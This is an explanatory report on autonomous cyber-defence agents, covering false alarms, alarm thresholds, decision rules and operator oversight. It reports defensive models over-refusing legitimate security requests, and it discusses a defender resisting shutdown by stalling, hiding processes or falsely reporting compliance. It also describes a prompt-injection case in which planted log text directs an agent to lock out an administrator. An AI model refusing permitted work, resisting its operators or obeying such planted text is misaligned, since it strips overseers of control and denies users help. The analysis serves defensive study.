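# Autonomous defensive systems: false alarms, disruption and conflict with their operators

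## What autonomous defensive systems are and how they can harm their owners

An autonomous defensive system, or defender, detects suspected attacks and acts against them without asking a person to approve each action. Most of the defenders discussed here are software that guards computer networks. They monitor accounts, machines and traffic, and when activity looks like an intrusion, they lock the account or disconnect the machine. Some military air defence systems act against missiles and aircraft in the same way. A defender's operator is the person or organisation with legitimate authority to direct it, change it or shut it down.

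Autonomous defensive systems have no agreed definition, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) acknowledged in a joint study with the Alan Turing Institute in London. The study suggested that, at a minimum, they do some of the work of human defenders at the speed of digital attacks, by protecting networks, detecting malicious activity and reacting to it. Because they react, unlike an ordinary alarm, a false detection can do more than waste somebody's time. By the time anyone notices the mistake, the system has already changed something, and the owner has to live with the change until someone reverses it.

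Defenders repeatedly sense what is happening, assess whether it is an attack, choose a response, act, and learn from the result. An error at any stage carries over into the next.

### A worked-out design

A NATO research group designed one such system, the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), between 2016 and 2020. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) imagined the agent aboard a single military vehicle, ship or drone, where hostile software had already got into at least one computer and radio contact with base was patchy or gone. The agent has to find and defeat the hostile software, while someone else repairs the weakness that let it in. The group knew of no existing agent with these abilities, so AICA is a proposed design and the examples of its use are invented.

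Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls such an agent (AICA) "a doer, not merely a watcher". He concedes that existing security tools also block suspicious connections and quarantine files. But they mostly cannot plan a response of several steps against a capable opponent and then repair the damage, which AICA has five functions for doing.

The agent begins with sensing and world state identification. It collects data from its surroundings and from itself, such as a changed file or a signal that someone has accessed a decoy web page. It compares the resulting picture with patterns it has learned and starts planning if it finds a match with a problematic one. The agent seldom has full or accurate knowledge of the system's state, so it has to infer part of it, and false alarms start with those inferences.

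Planning and action selection has two stages. A planner draws one or more proposals from a repertoire of responses and predicts their effects. A selector then checks the proposals against the agent's goals and the technical constraints, removes whatever does not fit, and adds preparatory or precautionary steps. When there is no time for this, Kott lets the agent fall back on simple condition-action rules, so its most urgent responses receive the least analysis.

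When the agent cannot reach a conclusion alone, it can consult other agents or a command centre and agree on a joint response with them. Its messages may reveal its presence to the intruder, so it sometimes has to work by itself.

During action execution, the agent carries out its plan step by step and monitors both the steps and their effects. It makes adjustments when a step's status is anything other than "done" or when warning signs appear in its surroundings. Some actions only gather more information, while others stop processes, cut connections, or delete software and data. Rules of engagement govern the destructive actions, which the agent may take only on the computer where it resides.

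Finally, in learning and knowledge improvement, the agent measures how far its results were from its goals and adds the lessons to the knowledge it will use next time.

Kott and colleagues describe the agents defending a parked vehicle. An infected maintenance computer passes malware to the vehicle's management system, where it starts probing the internal network for the battle management system. The agent on the infected system detects the probing and warns the agents elsewhere. One of them then detects a change to a configuration file outside scheduled maintenance. By the time the malware targets the radio, the agent there is blocking all configuration changes that lack special privileges. The agents isolate their systems from one another, start automated recovery and alert the maintenance team.

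In this story, everything goes right and the vehicle is standing still. But the evidence was a network scan and a file change at an odd hour, both of which a technician working late could produce. Isolating a moving vehicle's control systems would also be much more serious.

The designers acknowledge that their agent may "break" the computer it protects, disable important software or corrupt data, and they offer no guarantee against it. They argue that this risk has to be balanced against the death or destruction an enemy would cause if the agent did nothing. That argument is reasonable for a military vehicle under attack, but it justifies much less risk for a payroll department, which would lose less from most intrusions.

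### Why designers want autonomy

Kott gives three reasons for taking people out of the immediate decision. First, if someone seizes control of a car on a motorway, the response has to come within seconds or less, and no incident team can assemble in that time. Second, experts are scarce while the number of computerised systems keeps growing, and a driverless vehicle has no expert aboard. Third, sophisticated malicious software may begin by cutting or faking the system's communications with its control centre, so that staff there see nothing or see false signs that all is well.

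Kott nonetheless expects a competent centre to be more capable than the agent, and asks for a clear protocol by which each hands responsibility to the other. How much each reason for autonomy matters also depends on the setting. A severed link is a central worry on a battlefield, but in an office the link usually works, and the case for autonomy rests mainly on speed and the need for cover when nobody is at the desk.

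The evidence on speed grew stronger in the autumn of 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributes the rise to attackers' use of "agentic offensive frameworks". This software was originally meant for testing an organisation's defences with its consent, and it uses AI agents to carry out the steps of an intrusion. Compared with a human attacker who lacks them, the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. An attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. CISA, the NCSC's American counterpart, describes the same development in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive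 Frameworks* (2026). By November it had responded to numerous such incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure.

Neither agency concludes that machines should therefore respond alone. The NCSC says ordinary good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. CISA advises organisations to name the people who will carry out containment (cutting off a suspected account, machine or process) and to approve and test those actions beforehand. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that ideas for autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC does want such defences eventually. In July, Futurescot described the agency's vision of "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed. Faster attacks give people less time to decide, but the attack figures cannot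 show whether an automatic response does less harm than a late human one.

Vendors already sell security software that acts without waiting for an analyst. Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption in November 2022, and a year later announced that its security software for individual computers would contain compromised users by default. The software combines signals from devices, accounts, email and applications into a single incident, identifies the accounts and machines the attacker controls, and contains them. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can block a device's communications, isolate the device from most of the network, or disable a user's account. In August 2023, intruders at a medical research laboratory had reached a database server and begun stealing credentials, a first step towards 55 other devices. The software shut them out before any analyst acted. Microsoft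 says, based on its own internal data, that the feature has saved 91 percent of targeted devices from attempts to encrypt them.

Other companies sell similar products. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a commercially available AI agent that contains suspected account takeovers by itself.

Older defensive automation follows a playbook, which is a fixed list of steps for each kind of alert. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), contrasts this with agents built on large language models, which gather evidence, make a plan, call on other software and revise their decisions as they go. Because its steps are not fixed in advance, such an agent can handle situations that no playbook covers, but its operator has a harder time predicting what it will do.

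### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Writers on automation distinguish three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop or reverse the action in time. A system that needs approval for every action is not a defender as this report uses the term, though many products need approval for only some actions.

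An owner can easily misjudge which arrangement applies, as Microsoft's settings show. For each group of devices, an administrator chooses whether the software deals with threats automatically or only after approval. Microsoft recommends full automation. Attack disruption can still go ahead without manual approval at the level called "semi", where an administrator might reasonably expect a person to be involved. Only the setting for no automated response exempts a group from automatic containment, and Microsoft advises using it for few devices.

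The degree of human involvement can also change while the settings stay the same. Microsoft says that a customer's security team can undo every automatic action, which puts the team on the loop. But it also promotes the feature as working when the team might be offline, and during those hours the team is effectively out of the loop. Similarly, AICA's specification provides for a remote controller who can observe, direct and modify the agent, but Kott and colleagues accept that this control will often be impossible because the controller and agent cannot communicate.

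CSET's requirements for a trustworthy system include the power to redirect or terminate it. That power is only useful if a person notices the problem. According to guidance from the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. Kott doubts that intervening in real time would help at all.

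### Three failures

A defender can harm its owner in three quite different ways, and each calls for its own remedy.

An autonomous defensive system can raise a false alarm, mistaking harmless activity for an attack. Suppose a company moves its backups to a new server one weekend. The server opens and rewrites thousands of files in a few minutes, much as ransomware does when it encrypts them, so the defensive system isolates the server. There was no attack, so all the damage comes from the response. Microsoft puts its confidence for containment actions at 99 percent or higher. This figure refers to the precision of its detectors, which is the share of their alarms that correspond to real attacks. At exactly 99 percent, one containment in every hundred would be a response to harmless activity.

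The defender can also identify an attack correctly and still do more damage than the attacker. Suppose a hospital server that carries laboratory results is infected with a program that secretly uses its processor to mine cryptocurrency. The defender identifies the program and takes the server off the network, leaving the wards without results overnight. The miner would have used some electricity and slowed the server. Better detection would not prevent this failure, because the defender detected the program correctly but chose the wrong response.

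A defender can also act against its own operators. For example, it might lock out an administrator who logs in at night to switch it off because it is malfunctioning. In other clashes, two automatic systems with the same owner undo each other's work. Microsoft warns that some customers run scripts that regularly re-enable the accounts of all current employees, and that such a script could restore an account the defender had just disabled during an attack. Locking out an administrator is more serious, because that person may be the one who could have fixed the problem. Such a lockout can happen in three ways.

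The defender may raise a false alarm about its own operator if the rule or model it uses to tell intruders from staff misclassifies an administrator. Powerful accounts cannot be exempt, because attackers want them. Microsoft therefore contains compromised users whatever their privileges, including the domain administrators who control a whole network. Legitimate maintenance can also look hostile. CISA tells organisations to watch for disabled security tools as a sign of intrusion, and an operator who turns off a faulty defender produces the same sign.

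Language models can also treat a defender as an attacker, although refusing to help is much less serious than locking someone out. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that when people doing legitimate defensive work asked for help, models with safety training refused 43.8 percent of requests to harden a system and 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malicious software. Telling the model that the user had authorisation seemed, if anything, to make refusal more likely, perhaps because attackers make the same claim.

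An outsider may also manipulate the defender. An agent built on a language model reads log entries, emails and files, and an attacker can plant a sentence in one of them saying that the head of IT's account has been stolen and that the agent must disable it at once. If the agent treats this text as an instruction, it attacks its operator on the attacker's behalf. This is known as prompt injection. *LLM agents security duality* treats the influence of untrusted information on an agent's plans as a major security problem. *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of defensive agents, offers a partial safeguard. The agents' reports must pass a check before any action is taken, and a separate file limits what each agent may request. Such a check can block an action outside the agent's remit, but a permitted action aimed at the wrong target is harder to block.

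The defender may also resist an operator whom it recognises. In this case nobody has planted anything, and the system correctly registers a legitimate order to stop, but it stalls, hides a running process or falsely reports that it has complied. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown from its legitimate operators without resisting or manipulating them. In the AICA design, Kott requires something close to corrigibility by specifying that the agent must never deceive its human operators. The same design equips the agent with camouflage and deception for use against malicious software and requires it to preserve itself. Resisting an operator would take the same skills, though having them is no evidence that an agent would use them that way.

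The three cases can look identical to the administrator, because in each one the login fails and the defender keeps running. An investigator can separate them by asking what would have prevented the lockout. If correct information about who was logging in would have prevented it, the defender misidentified its operator. If it would not have happened without the planted text, an outsider manipulated the defender. If the defender was resisting its operator, the lockout would have happened even with correct identity information and no planted text, so neither stronger identity checks nor cleaner input data would prevent it.

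## Setting the alarm threshold when attacks are rare

Most detectors give each event a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless activity, such as a weekend backup that resembles ransomware. When a defensive system acts on its alarms automatically, the threshold also determines how often it disrupts ordinary work. Because attacks are rare, choosing a threshold is much harder than a detector's test results suggest.

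### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Detectors work in two main ways, as Axelsson explained in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In signature detection, someone writes a pattern for hostile behaviour in advance, and the detector raises an alarm when activity matches it. This works well for known attacks and poorly for new ones, and attackers who learn the pattern can vary their methods to avoid it. In anomaly detection, the detector learns what is normal for a user, machine or program and treats departures from it as suspect. It can catch new attacks and employees abusing legitimate access, but an attacker can gradually train it to accept hostile activity as normal.

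One influential approach to anomaly detection comes from immunology. The body makes immune cells called T cells with random receptors, and the thymus destroys those that bind to the body's own proteins. The remaining cells react only to something foreign. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues applied this process to data in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994). Their program generates random strings, discards any that match the protected files ("self"), and keeps the rest as detectors. If a detector later matches the files, they have changed. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

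Forrest's group then defined self by what programs do. A running program constantly makes system calls, which ask the operating system for services such as opening a file. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded short sequences of these calls during normal use and treated unfamiliar sequences as anomalies. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) describes early tests in which generally between 1 and 20 percent of the sequences during an intrusion were unfamiliar. A version for network traffic found all seven intrusions inserted into two months of traffic from 50 computers, with about two false alarms a day, according to *Mathematical and Statistical Opportunities in Cyber Security* (Meza, Campbell and Bailey, 2009). One university department could manage that, but at the same rate per machine, an organisation with 50,000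 computers would have 2,000 false alarms a day.

An anomaly detector establishes only that something is different. In their retrospective *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) reported that many of the anomalies detected in system calls were not malicious, including failed print jobs and misconfigured systems. A technician might find an alert about a failed print job useful, but an automated defender that responded by isolating the print server would make matters worse. Normal behaviour also varied between sites. Only 29 percent of the distinct call sequences that one printing program produced at MIT also appeared at the University of New Mexico, so a profile learned at one site would have raised constant alarms at the other.

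Hostile activity can also look normal. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) studies attackers who use programs already present on the computer. Windows, for example, includes a tool for managing certificates that can also download files. An intruder with a stolen password and this tool may do only things that a technician also does.

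The immune system also makes mistakes, as in autoimmune disease. In a 1997 paper, Forrest and colleagues preferred missed attacks to false alarms because another layer of protection might catch what one layer missed, a preference that makes sense only in systems with more than one layer.

### Why most alarms are false

A hypothetical company's systems record a million events a day, ten of which are attacks. Its detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless events. On an average day, it catches 9.9 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, because 999,990 of the events are harmless. About ten of the roughly 1,010 alarms are therefore real, a precision of just under 1 percent.

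Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let b be the base rate, which is the share of all events that are attacks. Let d be the detection rate, the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and f the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that raise one. Real alarms then make up b × d of all events, and false alarms make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is real alarms divided by all alarms:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

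With b at 0.00001, d at 0.99 and f at 0.001, precision is 0.0098. Catching every attack would raise it only to 0.0099, because harmless events produce nearly all the alarms. Reducing the false-positive rate, f, has a much larger effect. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms must fall to about ten a day, the same as the number of real ones, which requires f to be near 0.00001.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
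|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.00001% | 0.1 | 99% |

The table assumes that the detector still catches 99 percent of attacks as its false alarms fall. This is generous, because raising the threshold normally makes a detector miss more attacks. The last row matches the precision that Microsoft reports for its containment actions. To reach that precision, a detector that judged this company's events one at a time could make only one mistake in ten million. Microsoft's software judges whole incidents, so it makes fewer decisions and has more evidence for each.

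People tend to overlook base rates when they judge probabilities, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson first applied the idea to intrusion detection at a conference in 1999. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only 66 percent of its alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, and about 2 percent at a rate of one in 1,000. With a more realistic detection rate of 70 percent, the 66 percent would fall to 58 percent.

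Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were assumptions, and he knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied instead on studies of people running power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. An autonomous defender will keep isolating harmless machines no matter how many false alarms came before.

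Axelsson then compared published test results with his target false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The anomaly detectors' rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors came close, but in tests for DARPA, the US military research agency, signature detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them. He also expected the problem to grow, since faster computers would produce more log data while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

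Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, repeated the exercise with network data in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. He started with 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. He assumed that a detector wrongly flagged 0.37 percent of packets, a good result by the standards of published research. That produced about 442,700 false alarms an hour. If each analyst could check 12 an hour, the organisation would need about 147,600 analysts across four shifts.

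The result is extreme because it counts each packet as an event. Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when a detector classifies whole sessions, and software can also merge repeated alarms. The same false-positive rate can produce a handful of alarms or hundreds of thousands, depending on what counts as an event.

Other common measures hide the problem. The detector in the example classifies 99.9 percent of events correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999 percent correctly. Erbacher therefore rejects accuracy as a measure. He also found researchers using "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless events that raise alarms (0.1 percent for the example detector), the share of alarms that are false (99 percent), and the share of attacks missed (1 percent). Test data with an unrealistic share of attacks can also mislead. Erbacher mentions a test set in which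 40 percent of the samples were attacks, and the example detector would have a precision of 99.8 percent on that mixture.

Stamp's classifier for commands that misuse Windows programs had an average precision of 99.8 percent in laboratory tests. On live commands from many client machines, it produced far more false alarms than he expected, which he attributed to the low base rate of attacks. He advised against letting such a detector raise alerts without further filtering. A detector that produces too many false alarms to alert a person is even less suitable for disabling accounts by itself.

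### What security teams receive

Organisations seldom publish their alert records. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained 115.6 million network alerts from the security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The nine-person team's monitoring tool produced an average of about 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. In the later period, 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts, or about 0.01 percent, came from successful attacks.

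Other studies cite these figures as evidence that false alarms overwhelm analysts. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) does so in studying endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software on individual computers that records activity and can block it or isolate the computer. But the precision of the Illinois alerts was well above 0.01 percent. At least 27 percent came from real attacks that failed, mostly scans for weak points, and a defender would be right to block those. Another 49 percent had a legitimate explanation, and the researchers could not explain the remaining 24 percent. If failed attacks count as attacks, precision was between 27 and 51 percent, so a defender that acted on every alert would still have been wrong about half the time or more.

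The 1,114 alerts also came from only three incidents, and 1,101 of them concerned one compromised database server. An intruder entered it at 3.42 one morning in November 2021. The first alerts came two minutes later, but the tool raised nearly 18,000 alerts that day, and an analyst recognised the attack at 7.11. An automatic response could have started more than three hours earlier.

Despite the excess of alarms, network alerts did not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and a higher threshold would not have helped with those. The evidence comes from one research centre with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues caution that it may not apply to endpoint detection and response (EDR).

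*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) found that practitioners attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers", alarms that correctly identify an event the organisation has good reason to allow, such as the use of an outdated program. An analyst who knows the reason can ignore the alarm, but an autonomous defender would act on it unless someone had recorded an exception. Another remedy is to make the detection rules more specific. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that blames insufficiently specific rules for much of the unnecessary work, as well as criticism of machine-learning filters that only sort the alerts afterwards.

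### Detection within a limit on false alarms

An operator with a noisy detector cannot reasonably act on every alarm, but ignoring them all would make the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a middle course, with rules on how long to wait before responding. Another approach is to decide how many false alarms the organisation can tolerate and check how many attacks a detector finds within that limit.

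*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used this measure in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The company had 200 staff, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them, so he knew the true cause of every alarm. Each detector had 12 hours to learn what was normal before scoring began. He then ranked each detector's alarms from most to least suspicious and worked down the list until he reached ten false alarms a day. The detector's recall within the limit is the share of attacks it had found by that point. The main results are averages over ten simulated runs.

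| Detector | False alarms a day at its own setting | Recall at that setting | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Departures from normal behaviour | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for local activity | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Combined signals from tuned rules, shared between linked accounts and devices | 19 | 71% | 71% |

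Signatures had the highest recall of these five when false alarms did not matter, but they found no attacks within the false-alarm limit. The best results came from combining weak signals. In this method, each person, device or service has a risk score r between 0 and 1. A new signal with weight w changes the score to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signals of weight 0.5 raise it from 0 to 0.75, just above the alarm threshold of 0.7. Signals from rules that fire often count for less, and the score halves every six hours, so it usually takes several unusual events in quick succession to raise an alarm. Sharing some of the risk between linked accounts and devices helped most with attacks that crossed several systems.

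Canale also had language models review the alarms. The models reduced false alarms from about 33 a day to about three, but they also dismissed every alarm for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stage had detected. He then built a complete system in which a fixed rule sent the riskiest alarms to people even if the model dismissed them. This system detected 61 percent of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and 57 percent in three new runs.

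All these systems did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the rules. Recall fell from 85 percent on the familiar types to 22 percent on the new ones for the tuned rules, from 97 to 30 percent for the best combined method, and from 88 to 17 percent for the complete system. An operator who reduces false alarms by tuning against past attacks may therefore lose protection against future ones, and a test on past attacks would not reveal the loss.

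The simulation also favours the detectors. Every system keeps complete logs, and the 200-person company suffers about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real one would. With fewer attacks, the same number of false alarms would mean much lower precision. Results were worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where signals for first-time behaviour fired 32,000 times a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, Canale's systems detected the activity of the laboratory's test attackers only once.

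### When operators look like attackers

Much of the harmless activity that triggers alarms comes from the people who run and protect the system. In one of Canale's tests, about half of the false alarms from the combined signals came from harmless activity he had added because it resembled an attack, including incident response, product launches and nightly backups.

For example, an engineer may use emergency access to bypass normal controls during an outage, and an insider stealing data may use it in the same way. Incident records and on-call schedules can distinguish the two, but a detector that can't check them has to flag both people or neither.

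Backups resemble theft because both involve copying a lot of data. In the simulation, detectors that ignored the time of day raised alarms on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 attacks involving unusual volumes of copying between sites. When Canale measured normal volume separately for each account, table and hour, or for each copying route, the system found 29 of 39 thefts of this general kind with no additional false alarms. He added this measure after seeing the failure, so the result shows that the right context can help with a known problem, but a new kind of backup might still cause trouble.

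Security tests are harder to separate from real attacks because they imitate them. At the Illinois centre, penetration tests by outside firms accounted for 2.7 million alerts. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking system.

A defender that responds automatically can disrupt such tests. Prinos and Brush, who work for a company that sells automated penetration testing, ran repeated authorised attacks against a laboratory network protected by Microsoft Defender. Alerts from earlier runs accumulated and raised the machines' risk scores. Defender then contained user accounts, isolated machines and stopped the testing tool, so several consecutive tests produced almost no results. It had identified the attack techniques correctly but had no information that the owners had ordered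 them. In Canale's simulation, too, two of the 16 daily automatic containment actions were against harmless activity that resembled an attack.

### When normal activity changes

A threshold can stop working when the organisation changes. In the simulation, a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday together raised false alarms from 30 to 35 a day. Growth had a larger effect. When Canale increased staff and traffic tenfold, false alarms from signatures rose from about 4,600 to 65,000 a day. One of the better systems had found 62 percent of attacks within the limit of ten, but after the increase it found only 32 percent. We would expect this drop from Axelsson's argument, because there was now ten times as much harmless activity for each attack.

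Frequent software changes can also reduce detection without causing more alarms. A program that nobody has run before is suspicious in a company that seldom installs software. When 300 harmless new programs arrived each day, the system that discounts common signals gave little weight to whether a program was new, and its recall for attacks using new malicious programs fell from 70 to 5 percent.

In tests on real files, thresholds also failed to hold the false-positive rate steady. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of data and set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. In two of the following months, the actual rates were 0.35 and 0.62 percent, even though the classifier still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly. Another classifier flagged 0.09 percent of harmless programs built with familiar development tools and 29.9 percent of those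 built with unfamiliar ones, so a company could cause such a jump by changing software supplier.

According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft advises running each new EDR policy for 30 days in a mode that records what it would have blocked. The operator then adds exceptions for the company's own applications before turning on blocking. Thirty days would cover a monthly payroll run but could easily miss the year-end accounts or an annual security test.

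This procedure applies to rules the operator controls. For Defender's automatic containment, operators can exclude particular accounts but cannot see how the classifier reaches each decision. They can still learn how often it is wrong on their network by checking each containment against what the user or machine was doing.

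## Choosing which responses may be automatic

An operator who knows how often a detector is wrong must still decide what the defender may do about an alarm. A salesperson's laptop and the server that takes customers' payments may show the same suspicious activity, but cutting off the server by mistake does far more harm, so each response needs its own threshold.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that some suspicious activity has probability p of being an attack, and the defender can either act or do nothing. Let L be the loss avoided by acting on a real attack, and C the cost of acting on harmless activity. Acting saves L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so it pays on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Solving for p gives the break-even rule:

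act when p > C / (C + L)

Two invented examples show how much the threshold can vary. Isolating a laptop by mistake costs $500 in lost work, and isolating one that an intruder controls avoids a loss of $50,000, so the threshold is 500 / 50,500, or about 1 percent. Stopping the payment server by mistake costs $200,000 in lost sales, and stopping it during a real attack avoids a loss of $500,000, so the threshold is 200,000 / 700,000, or about 29 percent. If the probability of an attack is 10 percent, the defender should isolate the laptop but leave the server running.

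A response causes disruption even when the attack is real, because customers cannot pay while the server is down. L is therefore the damage the attack would have done minus the damage the disruption does. If the two are equal, L is zero and no probability of an attack is high enough to justify acting. This is why the defender was wrong to disconnect the hospital server that had the cryptocurrency miner on it.

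When the defender knows only that an alarm has sounded, p is the detector's precision. At the hypothetical company with a million events a day, the detector's precision was just under 1 percent, almost exactly the laptop threshold. If the defender isolated a laptop at every alarm, it would avoid about $495,000 of losses a day at a cost of about $500,000. It would also cut off 1,000 laptops a day. The support desk might reconnect one laptop in half an hour, but it could not reconnect 1,000 that quickly, so each mistake would cost well over $500.

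### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each decision as separate, but a defender's mistakes often come in groups. If a routine software update makes 10,000 laptops behave in the same unfamiliar way, a defender with a 1 percent threshold may isolate them all. Even at $500 each, that would cost $5 million, and the company could do little work until someone reconnected them. A human analyst with the same suspicions would probably notice the pattern after the first few laptops.

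A single figure for C also doesn't show whether anyone can undo the response. An operator can reconnect an isolated laptop in minutes and learn from the mistake, but if the defender wipes the laptop, any work without a backup is lost. C should include the worst plausible result as well as the usual one, and for an irreversible action the worst result may account for most of C.

The rule also needs a genuine probability of attack, which few detectors provide. Canale tested this in his simulated company with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for harmless activity). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The detector that combined signals and weighted them by rarity scored 0.24, and a better-tuned version scored 0.10. The confidence levels that two language models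 gave for their own verdicts scored 0.25 and 0.18. Smaller models that Canale trained himself gave 90 percent confidence for every answer. A detector's scores may still rank alarms usefully, but an operator can't treat an alarm score of 0.3 as a 30 percent chance of attack without checking what share of past alarms with that score were real.

Finally, the rule compares only acting now with never acting, but a defender can usually wait for more evidence. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the payment server is under attack. Stopping it at once gains $80,000 on average (0.4 × $500,000 − 0.6 × $200,000). Suppose also that a five-minute check would settle the question, but the delay would let a real attacker do $50,000 of damage. Waiting for the check gains more, $180,000 on average (0.4 × $450,000), because the defender never stops the server by mistake.

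For the laptop, the same 40 percent suspicion leads to the opposite choice, isolating it at once, because a mistaken isolation costs so little. Immediate isolation gains $19,700 on average, while waiting for the check would gain only $18,000 if a real attacker could do $5,000 of damage in the meantime.

### When to stop waiting

This is an optimal stopping problem, in which a decision-maker receives information gradually and must choose the best moment to act. Someone selling an asset faces the same problem, since a better offer may follow the current one. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) applies the theory to a network of 31 servers that both customers and intruders enter through a public gateway.

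Time in his model passes in steps, each standing for 30 seconds. At every step the defender counts severe alerts, lesser warnings and login attempts. It cannot observe directly whether an intruder is inside, so it keeps a belief state b, the probability of an intrusion given everything it has seen so far. Let q be the chance that an intrusion begins during a step. Before the new counts arrive, the belief becomes b′ = b + (1 − b) × q. If the new counts have probability z₁ during an intrusion and z₀ during normal operation, Bayes' rule gives

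new belief = (b′ × z₁) / (b′ × z₁ + (1 − b′) × z₀)

Suppose the belief is 0.5 percent and the next counts are five times as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation. The belief rises to 2.5 percent, if we ignore the small chance that an intrusion has just begun. Two more such readings raise it to 11 and then 39 percent. A defender would isolate the laptop after the first reading and stop the payment server after the third, a minute later. The calculation assumes that each reading is independent evidence. If one unusual backup produced all three, they should count for little more than one reading.

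At each step the defender either continues or "stops", which in this theory means taking a defensive action. Continuing earns a reward S for keeping the service running, but costs D if an intruder is inside. Acting gives up S for that step and earns a reward G if there is an intrusion. When the defender has only one action, its immediate advantage over waiting is b × (G + D) − S, which is positive when

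b > S / (G + D)

This is the break-even rule again, with S as the penalty for a mistake and G + D in place of C + L. In one of Hammar's worked examples, S is 1, D is 1.1 and G is 1, so the one-step threshold is about 48 percent. The best threshold over a longer period is at least this high, because a defender that waits can still act later on better evidence.

Hammar proves that, within the model, a threshold policy gives the best average result for a single action if an intrusion does more harm per step than the service is worth. The defender waits while the estimated probability of an intrusion is below a fixed level and acts as soon as it reaches that level.

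Hammar's test defender had three actions, which it had to take in a fixed order. It first revoked user certificates to recover stolen accounts, then blocked internet addresses the detector had flagged, and finally blocked all traffic from outside. Hammar proves that when a defender has several actions, each has its own threshold, and no threshold is lower than the one before it. The proof requires that the higher the alert count, the more strongly it indicates an intrusion. That condition could fail if a skilled intruder switched off the logging, because an unusually quiet network would then be suspicious.

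Hammar's program found the thresholds by nudging them up and down, simulating an intrusion with each version and moving towards the better result. He based the simulation on 21,000 measurements from a virtual copy of the network. In those measurements, the alert counts for normal operation and intrusion mostly overlapped. He then tested the thresholds on the virtual copy against three scripted attackers. A defender using the thresholds prevented nearly every intrusion, seldom acted too early and did much better than one that acted on every alert. It acted too early more often against the two attackers who set off fewer alerts.

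These attackers followed fixed scripts, and Hammar trained a separate policy for each. The defender learned only when to act, not which action to take, although later parts of the thesis relax both restrictions. The defender's behavior also depends on how often attacks are assumed to occur. In the worked example, an intrusion has a 1 percent chance of starting at each step, which would mean one every 50 minutes on average if steps lasted 30 seconds. If an operator kept that figure on a network with one intrusion a year, the defender would greatly overestimate the chance of an intrusion.

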